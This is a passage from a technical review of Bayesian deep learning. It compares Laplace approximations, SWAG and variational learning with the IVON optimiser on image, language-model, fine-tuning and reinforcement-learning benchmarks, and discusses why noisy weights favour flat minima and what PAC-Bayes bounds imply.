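In the SWAG paper, Maddox and colleagues found that the Laplace approximation performed clearly worse than SWAG on CIFAR-100. Two years later, in *Laplace Redux*, Daxberger and colleagues presented it as competitive with SWAG, deep ensembles and variational learning, but they tested a different version. Maddox and colleagues had sampled all the weights around the ordinary SGD solution, so their Laplace approximation lacked SWAG's better centre. Daxberger and colleagues applied the approximation only to the last layer and computed the average prediction with a formula instead of sampling, which avoids the damage that sampling can do.

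On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, their default version had the lowest calibration error of the methods they tried and kept the trained network's accuracy. Both versions had a lower log loss than the trained network on distorted images. The version that did best on distorted images was slightly less well calibrated on ordinary ones.

They also tested five realistic shifts, including tumour images from new hospitals, satellite pictures from other regions and years, and product reviews by new customers. The last-layer Gaussian was much better calibrated than the trained network alone. It was about as well calibrated as deep ensembles and, on the four classification tasks, as temperature scaling. These results weaken the case that a Gaussian is necessary under shift, although the SWAG results on STL-10 support that case.

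The last-layer Laplace approximation added almost nothing to a single network's training or prediction time. SWAG nearly doubled the training time and, with 30 draws, took more than ten times as long to predict.

Daxberger and colleagues also ran the kind of test that Farquhar recommends, in which data arrive in stages. A small network learned ten versions of the handwritten-digit task in turn, each with the pixels in a different order. When the Laplace approximation from each stage served as the prior for the next, the network was about 96% accurate after all ten. With ordinary training, it lost accuracy on the earlier tasks. The Gaussian greatly improved accuracy here because it changed what the network learned next. The argument about unchanged predictions applies only when the Gaussian is fitted after all training has finished.

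### Fine-tuned language models

These image classifiers are small by current standards, and neither method has become a routine part of training large models, though researchers still use and develop both. *laplax* (2025) introduced software for Laplace approximations. *Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing* (2025) applies SWAG to networks that model the forces between atoms, with a covariance formula that halves only the diagonal part. However, Roy and colleagues and Hauberg found that Laplace approximations over all the weights become less reliable as networks grow.

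Work on language models therefore mostly concerns fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with a small dataset. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) argues that the benefits of Bayesian methods are unclear during initial training, where data are plentiful and the models already seem fairly well calibrated. Fine-tuning, however, tends to make them overconfident.

The paper's method, Laplace-LoRA, uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin, trainable matrices to some layers. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, rank-8 matrices have about 66,000 trainable entries, compared with 16.8 million weights in the layer itself. Laplace-LoRA fits a Gaussian around the trained values of these entries, in every layer that has them.

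*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks such methods on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Its results show how overconfident fine-tuning can make a model. On Winogrande, a set of sentences that each have two possible completions, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 51% to 76% but raised the log loss from 1.66 to 2.61. Assigning each completion a probability of one half would give a log loss of only 0.69.

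A Gaussian has plenty of room to improve a log loss like that, but much less room to improve results on other standard tests. On a set of school science questions, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. Samplawski and colleagues argue that on such data, Bayesian fine-tuning uses a lot of computation just to calibrate a model that could already do the task. They found that temperature scaling was often competitive with recent Bayesian methods on these tests.

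One of those methods, TFB, fits a Gaussian around a fine-tuned model without using curvature. It searches for the largest width that keeps accuracy on a chosen dataset within a set tolerance. This guards against sampled weights that perform badly, but the width then reflects how much noise can be added to the weights before accuracy drops too far, rather than how uncertain the weights are given the data.

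As Samplawski and colleagues increased the number of Winogrande fine-tuning examples, all the methods, including ordinary fine-tuning, converged to similar performance. We would expect this if the benefit comes from a broad posterior, since more data narrow it.

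## What is gained by learning the Gaussian during training?

Variational learning, unlike the Laplace approximation and SWAG, adjusts the Gaussian's mean and widths throughout training, so the Gaussian influences which weights training finds. For decades variational learning worked well only on small networks. The optimiser IVON, which learns a diagonal Gaussian with little more computation than Adam, made the method practical for larger ones. In most tests IVON has given better log loss and calibration than AdamW and slightly higher accuracy, but its developers ran most of those tests.

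### The variational objective

The aim is to find the Gaussian q with the smallest KL divergence from the posterior. The posterior itself is out of reach, but Bayes' rule splits its logarithm into separate terms:

KL(q ‖ posterior) = E_q[log q(w) − log p(D | w) − log p(w)] + log p(D)

Here E_q is the average over weights drawn from q. The term log p(D), the one that is hard to compute, does not depend on q and can be dropped. The average of log q(w) − log p(w) is the divergence of q from the prior. That leaves

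F(q) = E_q[−log p(D | w)] + KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term is the training loss, summed over the examples and averaged over the Gaussian. The second is a penalty for moving away from the prior. Since a KL divergence is never negative, −F cannot exceed log p(D), which MacKay called the evidence. This is why −F is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Khan and Rue's objective, the average loss minus the entropy, is the same quantity with the terms grouped differently.

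To see what this does to the width, take one weight with a Gaussian of mean m and standard deviation s, and a prior with mean zero and standard deviation s₀. If the summed training loss ℓ has curvature H around m, then

F ≈ ℓ(m) + ½Hs² + ½[(s² + m²)/s₀² − 1 − ln(s²/s₀²)]

Widening the Gaussian raises the average loss by ½Hs², but it also lowers the logarithmic term. The two effects balance when

1/s² = H + 1/s₀²

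With s₀ = 1, the best width is 0.01 if H is 10,000, 0.1 if H is 100 and 0.71 if H is 1. Where the loss is completely flat, the Gaussian is as wide as the prior. A diagonal Gaussian applies this rule to each weight separately, so each of the 1,000 weights in the earlier regression example got a variance of ½.

The Laplace approximation uses the same formula, but H is the curvature at one point. In the exact variational solution, H is the curvature averaged over the Gaussian, and the mean is where the gradient of the loss plus the prior's penalty, averaged over the Gaussian, is zero. Khan describes this as accounting for the mean's neighbourhood as well as the mean.

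In the network that judges fruit by colour, the Laplace approximation has mean 1.48 and variance 1.81, whereas minimising F gives a Gaussian with mean 1.73 and variance 1.96, which allows for the exact posterior's skew towards large weights. For a red fruit, the probability of "apple" is 0.756 with Laplace, 0.786 with the variational Gaussian and 0.783 with the exact posterior. For the deeper red of colour +3, the probabilities are 0.837, 0.864 and 0.876 respectively.

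Kim (2026), in *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, objects that minimising this divergence tends to miss some of the posterior's peaks, and instead fits q by matching the gradient of its log density to the gradient of the posterior's log density. Missing peaks may matter little for a single Gaussian. In the image classifiers that Ryum and Kang studied, a Gaussian on one peak predicted much better than one placed between two peaks.

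### Why early versions did not scale

Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp proposed training of this kind in 1993. They added Gaussian noise to the weights and adjusted the amount during training to balance the expected error against the information in the weights, which is the KL term. They could compute the derivatives exactly, but only for a network with one layer of nonlinear units and linear outputs.

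In 2011 Alex Graves replaced the exact calculation with random estimates, which made the method applicable to almost any network. In 2015 Charles Blundell and colleagues published Bayes by Backprop, in which each weight is w = m + σz, where z is drawn from a standard normal distribution. With z held fixed, the usual gradient calculation gives the derivatives with respect to m and σ, so a standard optimiser can adjust both.

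Earlier methods for learning the Gaussian during training performed poorly even on networks of moderate size. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) lists the explanations that researchers offered, including noisy gradients, poor priors and the wrong temperature. A diagonal Gaussian doubles the number of quantities to learn, and randomly sampling the weights adds to the noise from small batches. Theoretical results, such as the proof that very wide variational networks ignore the data, suggested that the objective itself might be at fault. Many researchers concluded that a Bayesian neural network had to give up accuracy to get good uncertainty estimates.

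Khan, one of IVON's developers, blames the optimisers instead. Moving the mean by 0.01 changes a Gaussian of width 0.01 by half a nat, but a Gaussian of width 1 by only 0.00005 nats. A step that suits one weight can therefore be far too large or too small for another. This is corrected by natural-gradient methods, which measure each step by how much it changes the distribution. For a Gaussian, this amounts to dividing the loss gradient by the curvature.

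In 2019, Kazuki Osawa and colleagues got promising results on ImageNet with VOGN, a natural-gradient method. To estimate the curvature, VOGN squares the gradient of each example separately, whereas standard software computes only the average gradient of a batch. This roughly doubled the computation needed for training.

### One step of IVON

IVON avoids the separate gradients. For each weight it stores a mean m and a running estimate h of the curvature of the average loss. Its steps correspond closely to Adam's:

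| Step | Adam | IVON |
|---|---|---|
| Choose where to take the gradient ĝ | The current weights | A random draw, w = m + σz |
| Estimate the scale ĥ | ĝ² | ĝ(w − m)/σ² |
| Update the running average h | h ← β₂h + (1 − β₂)ĥ | The same, plus a small correction |
| Move the weights | Subtract α ĝ/√h | Subtract α(ĝ + δm)/(h + δ) from m |
| Set the width | None | σ = 1/√(λ(h + δ)) |

Here α is the learning rate, β₂ is a number just below one, and δ is the weight decay, which acts as the prior. Setting λ to the number of training examples gives the standard objective. Both optimisers also replace ĝ with a running average of recent gradients when they update the weights.

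To estimate the curvature, the method multiplies the gradient at each draw w by (w − m)/σ² and averages over draws. Near m, the gradient at w is roughly the gradient at m plus the curvature times (w − m). After the multiplication, the first term averages to zero because w − m does, and the second averages to the curvature because (w − m)² averages to σ². For a Gaussian, this average equals the curvature averaged over the whole distribution, as the variational objective requires. The estimate also works for ReLU networks, whose gradients have jumps.

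Suppose that λ = 10,000, m = 0.5, h = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, so σ is 0.01. The draw is z = +1, which gives w = 0.51, and the gradient there is 0.20. The curvature estimate is 0.20 × 0.01/0.0001 = 20. With β₂ = 0.99999, h rises only from 0.99 to 0.9902. With a learning rate of 0.1, the mean moves by

−0.1 × (0.20 + 0.01 × 0.5)/1.0002 = −0.0205

to 0.4795, and the width barely changes. In its first step from the same position, Adam would move the weight by the whole learning rate whatever the size of the gradient, because it divides the gradient by its own absolute value.

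An estimate of 20 is far too high if the true curvature is 1. If the draw had been z = −1 instead, the gradient at w = 0.49 would have been 0.18 and the estimate −18, and the two estimates average to 1. Single estimates are this noisy whenever the Gaussian is narrow, so IVON has to average over a very large number of steps.

Negative estimates could eventually make h + δ negative, which would leave the width undefined. The correction in the table, ½(1 − β₂)²(h − ĥ)²/(h + δ), prevents this by ensuring that one step can at most halve h + δ, however negative the estimate is.

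Adam's squared gradient is a poor substitute for the curvature. When Shen and colleagues used it to set the widths of the Gaussian over the weights of a small image network trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 88.8% and log loss was 0.464. IVON's curvature estimate gave 92.6% and 0.219 with the same memory. VOGN, which squares each example's gradient separately, did almost as well, at 92.4% and 0.226, but needed nearly twice the memory.

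### GPT-2

Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 models of three sizes from scratch on about 50 billion tokens of web text. Held-out perplexity was lower with IVON than with AdamW at every size: 17.9 against 18.1 for 125 million weights, 14.1 against 14.5 for 355 million, and 12.6 against 13.0 for 773 million. The difference for the largest model is about 0.03 nats per token. These gains were modest, but earlier variational methods had not trained language models of this size from scratch.

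These figures appear to be for a single network with its weights set to the Gaussian's mean, since Shen and colleagues report that averaging predictions over more than eight draws lowered perplexity further. If so, the headline improvement comes from finding better weights, without any Bayesian model averaging.

The comparison was slightly uneven. Shen and colleagues took AdamW's settings from earlier work and list one learning rate, but they tuned IVON on a smaller model and list a different learning rate for each size. Both optimisers took 100,000 steps, but IVON needed 23% more time for the smallest model and 19% more for the middle one. AdamW could have used that time for further training. Shen and colleagues think unoptimised code may explain part of the difference in speed.

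Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2026) later trained the 125-million-weight model again with the same set-up in *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction*, and got 18.0 for IVON and 18.4 for AdamW. IVON did better both times, but AdamW's result differed by 0.3 between the two papers, which is more than the 0.2 gap in the original comparison. The gaps for the two larger models are therefore better evidence than the gap for the smallest.

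Daheim and colleagues tested an extension that makes IVON's updates less noisy. It periodically computes the gradient and curvature on a much larger batch and uses them to correct the estimates from small batches. This lowered perplexity to 17.4 after the same number of steps. However, each step needs more gradient calculations, and tripling the batch size gave similar results for the same computation, so the correction saved no training time.

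### Image classifiers

Shen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network with about 26 million weights, on ImageNet. Accuracy was 77.5% with IVON, 76.6% with SGD and 75.2% with AdamW. Log loss was 0.869 with IVON, 0.917 with SGD and 1.018 with AdamW, and calibration error was 2.2 percentage points with IVON, 3.8 with SGD and 6.6 with AdamW. IVON's figures are averages over 64 draws from the learned Gaussian, but the Gaussian's mean alone was nearly as accurate, at 77.3%.

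SGD is a fairer comparison for IVON than AdamW, which badly overfitted the smaller image datasets. On CIFAR-100, AdamW reached only 64.1% accuracy, while SGD reached 74.5% and IVON 75.1% with the same network. Shen and colleagues say that a different setting might have brought AdamW closer to SGD on ImageNet.

IVON's accuracy advantage on ImageNet may not be robust. In 2026 Daheim and colleagues again trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, giving each optimiser the same number of examples, and found that IVON, SGD and AdamW reached similar accuracy. Three of the four authors had worked on IVON, so bias against it is unlikely to explain the result.

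IVON also works poorly with batch normalisation, a layer that standardises signals and is found in most such networks. Shen and colleagues replaced it with another kind of normalisation for the ImageNet experiments, so their comparison does not show which optimiser is best for the usual ResNet-50.

They also compared several ways of getting a Gaussian, using a network with 272,000 weights trained on CIFAR-10:

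| Method | Accuracy | Log loss | Calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 90.0% | 0.589 | 7.4 |
| SGD | 91.9% | 0.288 | 4.0 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 91.1% | 0.289 | 5.3 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 91.5% | 0.284 | 3.3 |
| SWAG | 92.5% | 0.230 | 2.4 |
| VOGN | 92.4% | 0.226 | 0.8 |
| IVON | 92.7% | 0.219 | 0.8 |

Bayes by Backprop uses the same kind of Gaussian and the same objective as IVON, but it was less accurate than SGD and its log loss was no better. This supports Khan's view that poor optimisation was much of the problem. VOGN, the earlier natural-gradient method, performed almost as well as IVON but took 0.68 hours to train, compared with 0.38 for IVON, SGD and AdamW.

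SWAG did only slightly worse than IVON on ordinary test images. When Shen and colleagues distorted the images, IVON was best under mild distortion, but SWAG did clearly better than IVON under severe distortion. If the goal is to protect against unfamiliar data, learning the Gaussian during training is not obviously the better choice.

IVON also showed no gain with the same small network on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes. Its accuracy was 50.9% and its log loss 2.017, compared with 51.1% and 1.989 for SGD. When a network is small for its task, there is probably less uncertainty about its weights for a Gaussian to represent.

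The learned widths have uses besides prediction. Shen and colleagues used them to estimate how the loss on each ImageNet training example would change if that example had been left out. The total closely followed the loss on unseen images during training, while a similar estimate from AdamW fell almost to zero, like the training loss. But they chose IVON's starting curvature partly to make this estimate accurate, so the widths may be less informative without such tuning.

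### The starting width

IVON needs an initial value for the curvature, h₀, which sets the Gaussian's initial width. On CIFAR-10 with the 272,000-weight network, Shen and colleagues found that accuracy was highest, at 92.7%, with h₀ = 0.5. It fell to 86.7% with h₀ = 0.01 and to 9.9% with h₀ = 0.001, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. Setting h₀ too high did much less harm, and even h₀ = 5 gave 92.3%.

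The formula for σ explains the failure. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and the weight decay was 0.0002, so each weight starts with a standard deviation of 0.006 when h₀ = 0.5 and 0.13, about twenty times as much, when h₀ = 0.001. Gradients computed with such noisy weights contain little useful information.

Training is slow to correct a bad initial curvature estimate h₀. Shen and colleagues used β₂ = 0.99999 for GPT-2. At that setting, h₀ still has a weight of about 37% in the running average after 100,000 steps, the full length of their runs. The choice of h₀ therefore partly determines the width that IVON is supposed to learn. A smaller β₂ would let the curvature estimate adapt faster, but they found that values such as 0.9999 sometimes made training unstable.

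### Fine-tuning

Much of the work on IVON since 2024 concerns fine-tuning. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) uses IVON to train the small matrices that LoRA adds to a language model. It reports consistently better accuracy and calibration than AdamW, and better results than Laplace-LoRA.

Fine-tuning comparisons depend heavily on how well the baseline is tuned. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned all 440 million weights of the language model DeBERTaV3 on eight tasks, IVON averaged 91.1 and AdamW averaged 90.7. However, the model's creators had reported AdamW scores that average 91.4. Shen and colleagues could not reproduce those scores and lacked the computing power to try every setting the creators had recommended.

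Chen (2026), in *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference*, provides a test by someone who did not help to develop IVON. Chen used LoRA to fine-tune a model with 3 billion weights that answers multiple-choice questions about sound recordings, such as which marine mammal is calling or which of several sounds came first. The results are averages over ten random seeds and all the questions:

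| Measure | AdamW | IVON, average of 8 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.5% | 81.0% |
| Log loss | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Calibration error (percentage points) | 15.7 | 9.5 |
| Share of questions answerable with at most 5% errors | 41.8% | 58.4% |

The last row describes a model that may decline to answer when its confidence is low. Accuracy barely changed, and on the questions about the timing of sounds it was slightly lower with IVON (67.2% against 67.4%). But IVON's confidence was a much better guide to which answers were right. Chen compared IVON only with AdamW, so it is unclear whether temperature scaling would have done as well. Temperature scaling often matched Bayesian methods in the fine-tuning tests by Samplawski and colleagues.

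The Gaussian in Chen's experiments was also much narrower than Bayes' rule prescribes. The three training sets have about 8,100 questions in total, but Chen set λ to 10 million, which is equivalent to counting every question about 1,200 times. For a given curvature, this makes each width about 35 times smaller. Shen and colleagues likewise found that a λ well above the number of examples could stabilise fine-tuning on very small datasets and improve its results.

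### Reinforcement learning

*Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) uses the Gaussian for a different purpose. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes several answers to a problem and a program checks them. Training then raises the probability of the answers that scored above the average for that problem. If the answers are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from them.

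The usual way to get more varied answers is to raise the model's sampling temperature. This makes unlikely tokens more probable but never changes how the tokens rank by probability. Drawing different weights from the Gaussian can change that ranking, so it can lead to answers that the original model would almost never produce.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues tested this on two models with 7 billion weights each, Olmo 3 and Qwen2.5-Math, with 16 answers per problem. Drawing one set of weights per training step and using it for all 16 answers lowered the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 43.0% to 42.7% for Olmo and raised it from 45.4% to 46.2% for Qwen. Drawing four sets of weights and taking four answers from each raised the scores to 44.0% for Olmo and 46.9% for Qwen. The standard error of each score is about half a point or less, so the gain is fairly clear for Qwen but less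 certain for Olmo. On programming problems, Olmo's score rose from 13.8% to 15.2%.

The results depended on the amount of noise. The best results for Olmo with four sets of weights used λ = 10⁹. With λ = 10⁸, which makes the Gaussian about three times as wide, training collapsed and the final score was zero. With λ = 10¹⁰, the score was 41.4%, below that of the standard method. Drawing several sets of weights took about 1.5 times as long, because current software is designed to generate all answers from a single model.

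It is less clear how much the learned widths contributed. Before reinforcement learning, Venkatkrishna and colleagues fine-tuned both models with IVON. In Olmo, fewer than 8% of the curvature values ended more than 10% from their common starting value, and starting reinforcement learning from these learned values made almost no difference. But when they replaced the Gaussian with noise that had the same overall size and stayed equal for all weights, the method did worse than the standard one. Small differences in width may therefore matter, or the benefit may come from letting the noise adapt during reinforcement learning.

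### Tests by other researchers

Most of the favourable results come from a small group of researchers. Everyone who wrote the LoRA paper had worked on the original IVON paper, as had two of the three people who wrote the reinforcement learning study. This does not make the results wrong, and the same researchers also published the ImageNet runs in which IVON had no advantage. But IVON has several settings that matter, and its developers know how to tune them.

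Apart from Chen's study, one outside test was a 2021 competition in approximate Bayesian inference, which Wilson helped organise. The organisers ranked entries by how closely their predictions matched those of a very computationally intensive approximation to the exact posterior. An earlier version of IVON won both tracks, but the winning entry combined several Gaussians, and the ranking measured closeness to the posterior, not accuracy on new data.

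Results were less favourable in the small IVON experiment by Odgers and colleagues, where uncertainty grew with network size. A good optimiser cannot fix this if even the best diagonal Gaussian is too uncertain.

Other recent work uses IVON without testing whether it beats ordinary training. *DP-IVON-Gradsq* (2026) adapts it to differential privacy, which limits what a trained model can reveal about any one training example. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) uses IVON to study how models learn from examples in their input.

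In *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)*, Herbrich, Schlosser and colleagues (2026) learn a diagonal Gaussian without a gradient-based optimiser such as IVON. Their method passes Gaussian beliefs forwards and backwards through the network once per training example and updates each weight's mean and variance directly. They tested it on a regression network with 83 weights and 200 training points, repeating the test with 20 random datasets. For inputs outside the range of the training data, their method's median log loss was 0.80, compared with 4.05 for the best AdamW setting.

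Replacing the point with a Gaussian gave a large gain, but the test favoured the Gaussian. Herbrich and colleagues drew the true functions from the model's own prior, so the Bayesian assumptions were exactly right. They also measured the loss in regions with little training data, where a point estimate predicts as confidently as it does near the data. The largest network they trained had 1,932 weights, so the experiment does not show whether the advantage would hold at the scale of GPT-2.

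## Does the gain come from averaging predictions or from better weights?

A learned Gaussian can improve predictions in two ways. One can average the predictions of many networks drawn from it, as Wilson recommends, or use a single network with its weights set to the Gaussian's mean. Any gain from the single network comes from better weights. Tests of IVON that separate the two effects suggest that better weights account for most of the improvement in accuracy, while averaging usually accounts for most of the improvement in log loss.

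### One Gaussian, two ways to predict

Shen and colleagues reported results for IVON's mean alone and for the averaged predictions of 64 networks drawn from the same Gaussian. How much of the gain comes from averaging and how much from better weights varies a lot. The last row gives results for a small recurrent network that classifies film reviews.

| Task | Accuracy: SGD | Accuracy: mean | Accuracy: average | Log loss: SGD | Log loss: mean | Log loss: average |
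|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.63% | 77.30% | 77.46% | 0.917 | 0.884 | 0.869 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 74.46% | 74.51% | 75.14% | 1.083 | 1.284 | 0.912 |
| Film reviews | 85.06% | 89.55% | 87.73% | 0.468 | 0.428 | 0.568 |

On ImageNet, the mean weights alone account for 0.67 of the 0.83 percentage points of accuracy gained over SGD, and for about two-thirds of the improvement in log loss. On CIFAR-100, the mean weights are hardly more accurate than SGD and have a clearly worse log loss, so nearly all the gain comes from averaging predictions. On film reviews, averaging predictions loses some of the accuracy gained by the mean weights and makes the log loss worse than SGD's.

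Shen and colleagues made 13 such comparisons on images, using four networks on each of three smaller datasets and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. On average, the mean weights were 0.8 percentage points more accurate than SGD, and averaging predictions added a little under 0.4. For log loss, averaging predictions helped more than the better weights did, with average reductions of 0.12 and 0.06 respectively.

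The higher accuracy of IVON's mean could be due to its curvature-scaled steps rather than its noisy weights. Shen and colleagues also tested AdaHessian, an optimiser that uses curvature but adds no noise to the weights. IVON's mean was more accurate than AdaHessian in all 12 comparisons on the smaller datasets. This suggests the noise matters, although the two optimisers differ in other ways and AdaHessian was sometimes unstable.

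An older way of learning the Gaussian gives a similar result for accuracy. In *Variational Laplace for Bayesian neural networks*, Unlu and Aitchison (2020) compared the MAP estimate with a Gaussian learned by ordinary variational training on four image datasets. The Gaussian's mean had higher accuracy and lower log loss than the MAP estimate on all four. Averaging predictions over ten draws from the Gaussian gave lower accuracy than using the mean on every dataset, for example 67.3% instead of 68.8% on CIFAR-100, and higher log loss on three. Ten draws may be too few, and these are the best results from several strengths of the KL penalty.

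These results weaken the claim that the accuracy gain comes from representing uncertainty. A mean used alone is a point mass, so most of IVON's gain comes from finding a better point. SWAG's averaged weights were likewise about as accurate without the Gaussian. The Gaussian still helps to find a better point, but it can do this even if its widths don't match how uncertain anyone should be about the weights.

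The case for representing uncertainty is stronger for predicted probabilities. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, calibration error was 15.2 percentage points using the mean weights and 2.1 when predictions were averaged over sampled weights. However, Shen and colleagues did not include a comparison with temperature scaling applied to the mean-weight network, which might have achieved much of this improvement.

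### Why noisy weights lead to flat regions

For one weight, as noted earlier, averaging the loss over a narrow Gaussian adds a penalty of about half the curvature times the variance. With many weights, the penalties add up:

E[L(m + ε)] ≈ L(m) + ½ Σ Hᵢᵢσᵢ²

Here ε is the noise added to the weights m, Hᵢᵢ is the curvature for weight i and σᵢ² is the variance of its noise. A second-order expansion of the loss also contains the gradient times the noise and products of different weights' noise, but these terms average to zero when the noise has mean zero and is independent across weights.

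Suppose the loss for a single weight has a sharp minimum of 0.10 with curvature 100 and a flat minimum of 0.12 with curvature 1. Without noise in the weight, the sharp minimum is better. With noise of standard deviation 0.05, the average loss is 0.225 at the sharp minimum and 0.121 at the flat one. The flat minimum becomes better once the standard deviation exceeds about 0.02.

Unlu and Aitchison tested this penalty by adding it to the loss and training without random noise. Negative curvature would make the penalty negative, so they estimated the curvature from squared gradients, which are never negative. On CIFAR-100 this gave an accuracy of 71.4% and a log loss of 1.00, compared with 68.8% and 1.29 for the mean from ordinary variational training. The penalty can therefore help without noise, but computing it made each pass through the data take 2.7 times as long.

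Noisy training penalises curvature in a second way. *Rethinking Sharpness-Aware Minimization as Variational Inference* (Ujváry, Telek and colleagues, 2022) shows that taking finite steps with noisy gradients adds a term proportional to the learning rate, the noise variance and the square of the curvature. Unlike the first penalty, this one is never negative, so it also discourages regions where the loss curves sharply downwards.

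### How noise lowers the edge of stability

The learning rate also limits how sharp a minimum gradient descent can settle in. For one weight m with loss ½λm², a step with learning rate η multiplies m by 1 − ηλ, so the weight gets closer to the minimum only if the curvature λ is below 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.1, this threshold is 20. At a curvature of 19, each step multiplies m by −0.9, so the weight jumps from one side of the minimum to the other but settles. At 21, the factor is −1.1 and the jumps grow.

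Neural networks often train at this threshold. When gradient descent uses all the data at every step, the largest curvature in any direction, called the sharpness, tends to rise to about 2/η and stay there, while the loss continues to fall unevenly. Researchers call this the edge of stability. With a purely quadratic loss, training would diverge beyond the threshold, but in a network the curvature changes with the weights, and the growing jumps push the weights towards flatter regions.

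Ghosh, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability*, prove that noise in the weights lowers the threshold. They consider a quadratic loss and a Gaussian of fixed width, with each gradient averaged over S draws. For a single weight, their condition for the loss to fall on average simplifies to

λ < (2/η) × m² / (m² + σ²/S)

With a learning rate of 0.1, m = 1 and σ = 0.5, the threshold falls from 20 to 16 with one draw and to 18.8 with four. At m = 0.5, one draw lowers it to 10. The noise changes the gradient by λ times the displacement, so it disturbs the weight most where the curvature is high. A weight can therefore stay in a flat valley under noise that would push it out of a sharp one.

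Ghosh and colleagues tested this on a fully connected network, a ResNet-20 and a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. Adding weight noise to gradient descent lowered sharpness and raised test accuracy in all three. They found the same on datasets of house numbers and clothing images. In the fully connected network and the ResNet, sharpness closely followed the predicted threshold during training. Wider noise lowered sharpness further, until training diverged.

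Using fewer draws per step also lowered the sharpness, even though this estimates the average loss less accurately. On a quadratic loss, infinitely many draws would bring the threshold back to 2/η. Some of the flattening therefore comes from the randomness of the steps, not from the variational objective. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that explaining why variational learning generalises requires studying how the optimiser moves as well as what it minimises. Unlu and Aitchison's noise-free results suggest that the objective matters too.

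These experiments are less informative about how adding noise compares with ordinary training, because the baseline used all the data at every step, whereas SGD already has noise from its random batches. The theorem also assumes a Gaussian of fixed width, so it does not cover IVON. In experiments, however, IVON's sharpness, measured relative to its step size for each weight, stayed below the threshold typical of Adam and rose when the Gaussian was made narrower.

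### Why a flat region might generalise better

The penalty and the threshold explain why noisy training finds flat regions, but not why networks there should do better on new data. One argument uses PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit how much worse the loss on new data can be than the training loss ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). David McAllester introduced such bounds in the late 1990s. For a loss between 0 and 1, such as the error rate, a standard version is

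E_q[new loss] ≤ E_q[training loss] + √{[KL(q ‖ prior) + ln(2√N/δ)] / 2N}

This holds for every distribution q at once, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of N independent training examples. The prior must be fixed before seeing the data.

The bound favours a wide Gaussian in a flat region, where the KL term and the average training loss can both be small.

At the starting widths that Shen and colleagues used for their 272,000-weight network on CIFAR-10, the KL term is at least 3.4 nats per weight, or about 930,000 nats in total. With 50,000 training images, the bound then allows the error rate to rise by 3, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Guaranteeing a rise of at most 0.1 would require a total of no more than about 1,000 nats. Even a Gaussian centred on the prior's mean could then be only about 6% narrower than the prior.

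In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed informative bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples, and in 2024 Wilson and others did so for language models. Even a bound too loose to guarantee anything might rank solutions correctly. But the bound is on the average loss of networks drawn from the Gaussian, and it does not directly cover the network at the mean, where most of IVON's accuracy gain arises.

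The other argument, which originally motivated the search for flat minima, is about description length. If a sender and a receiver both have the training images, the sender can transmit the labels by sending a network's weights and the information needed to correct its predictions. The weights need fewer digits at a flat minimum than at a sharp one, where a small rounding error would spoil the predictions. Specifying a weight to within 0.1 instead of 0.01 saves 2.3 nats.

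With a suitable code, the expected length of the whole message equals the variational objective. The KL term is the expected length of the part that encodes the weights, and the average training loss is the expected length of the part that encodes the labels given the weights. A short message is evidence of a real pattern because, for any code chosen in advance, at most a fraction e⁻ᵏ of all possible sets of labels can have a message k nats shorter than a plain list.

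This argument has the same problem as the bound. Listing the CIFAR-10 training labels directly takes about 115,000 nats, and at IVON's starting widths, encoding the weights alone would take eight times as many.

### Changing the flatness without changing the network

In 2017 Laurent Dinh and colleagues objected that rescaling the weights can make the same network look flat or sharp. For example, if the network w₁ ReLU(w₂x) is trained with a squared-error loss on 1,000 examples, all with input 1 and target 1, the total loss is 500(w₁w₂ − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give identical predictions for every input, but the curvatures in the two weights sum to 2,000 at (1, 1) and 100,010 at (10, 0.1). Adding noise of standard deviation 0.01 to each weight therefore raises the expected loss by about 0.1 at (1, 1) and 5 at (10, 0.1). Both pairs of weights generalise equally well, so flatness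 measured in this way cannot determine generalisation.

One reply is to measure flatness relative to the size of the weights. If the noise in each weight is 1% of its value, the penalty in the example is 0.1 for both settings, because a larger weight's lower curvature exactly offsets its larger noise.

A Gaussian with learned widths makes a similar correction automatically. When each width has its best value for the curvature at the mean, the variational objective for one weight becomes

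ℓ(m) + m²/(2s₀²) + ½ ln(1 + s₀²H)

where ℓ is the total training loss, H is its curvature and s₀ is the prior's standard deviation. In the example, with s₀ = 1, the logarithmic terms add up to 6.91 at (1, 1) and 6.96 at (10, 0.1), so rescaling hardly changes them. The terms that come from the size of the weights rise from 1 to 50. The objective does favour (1, 1), but because the prior favours small weights, not because the region is flatter.

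PAC-Bayes bounds also remain valid despite the objection. They hold for every Gaussian simultaneously, so one can rescale a network to a flatter equivalent before computing the bound. A flat setting of the weights can therefore support a good guarantee, but a sharp one does not imply that the network generalises badly.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

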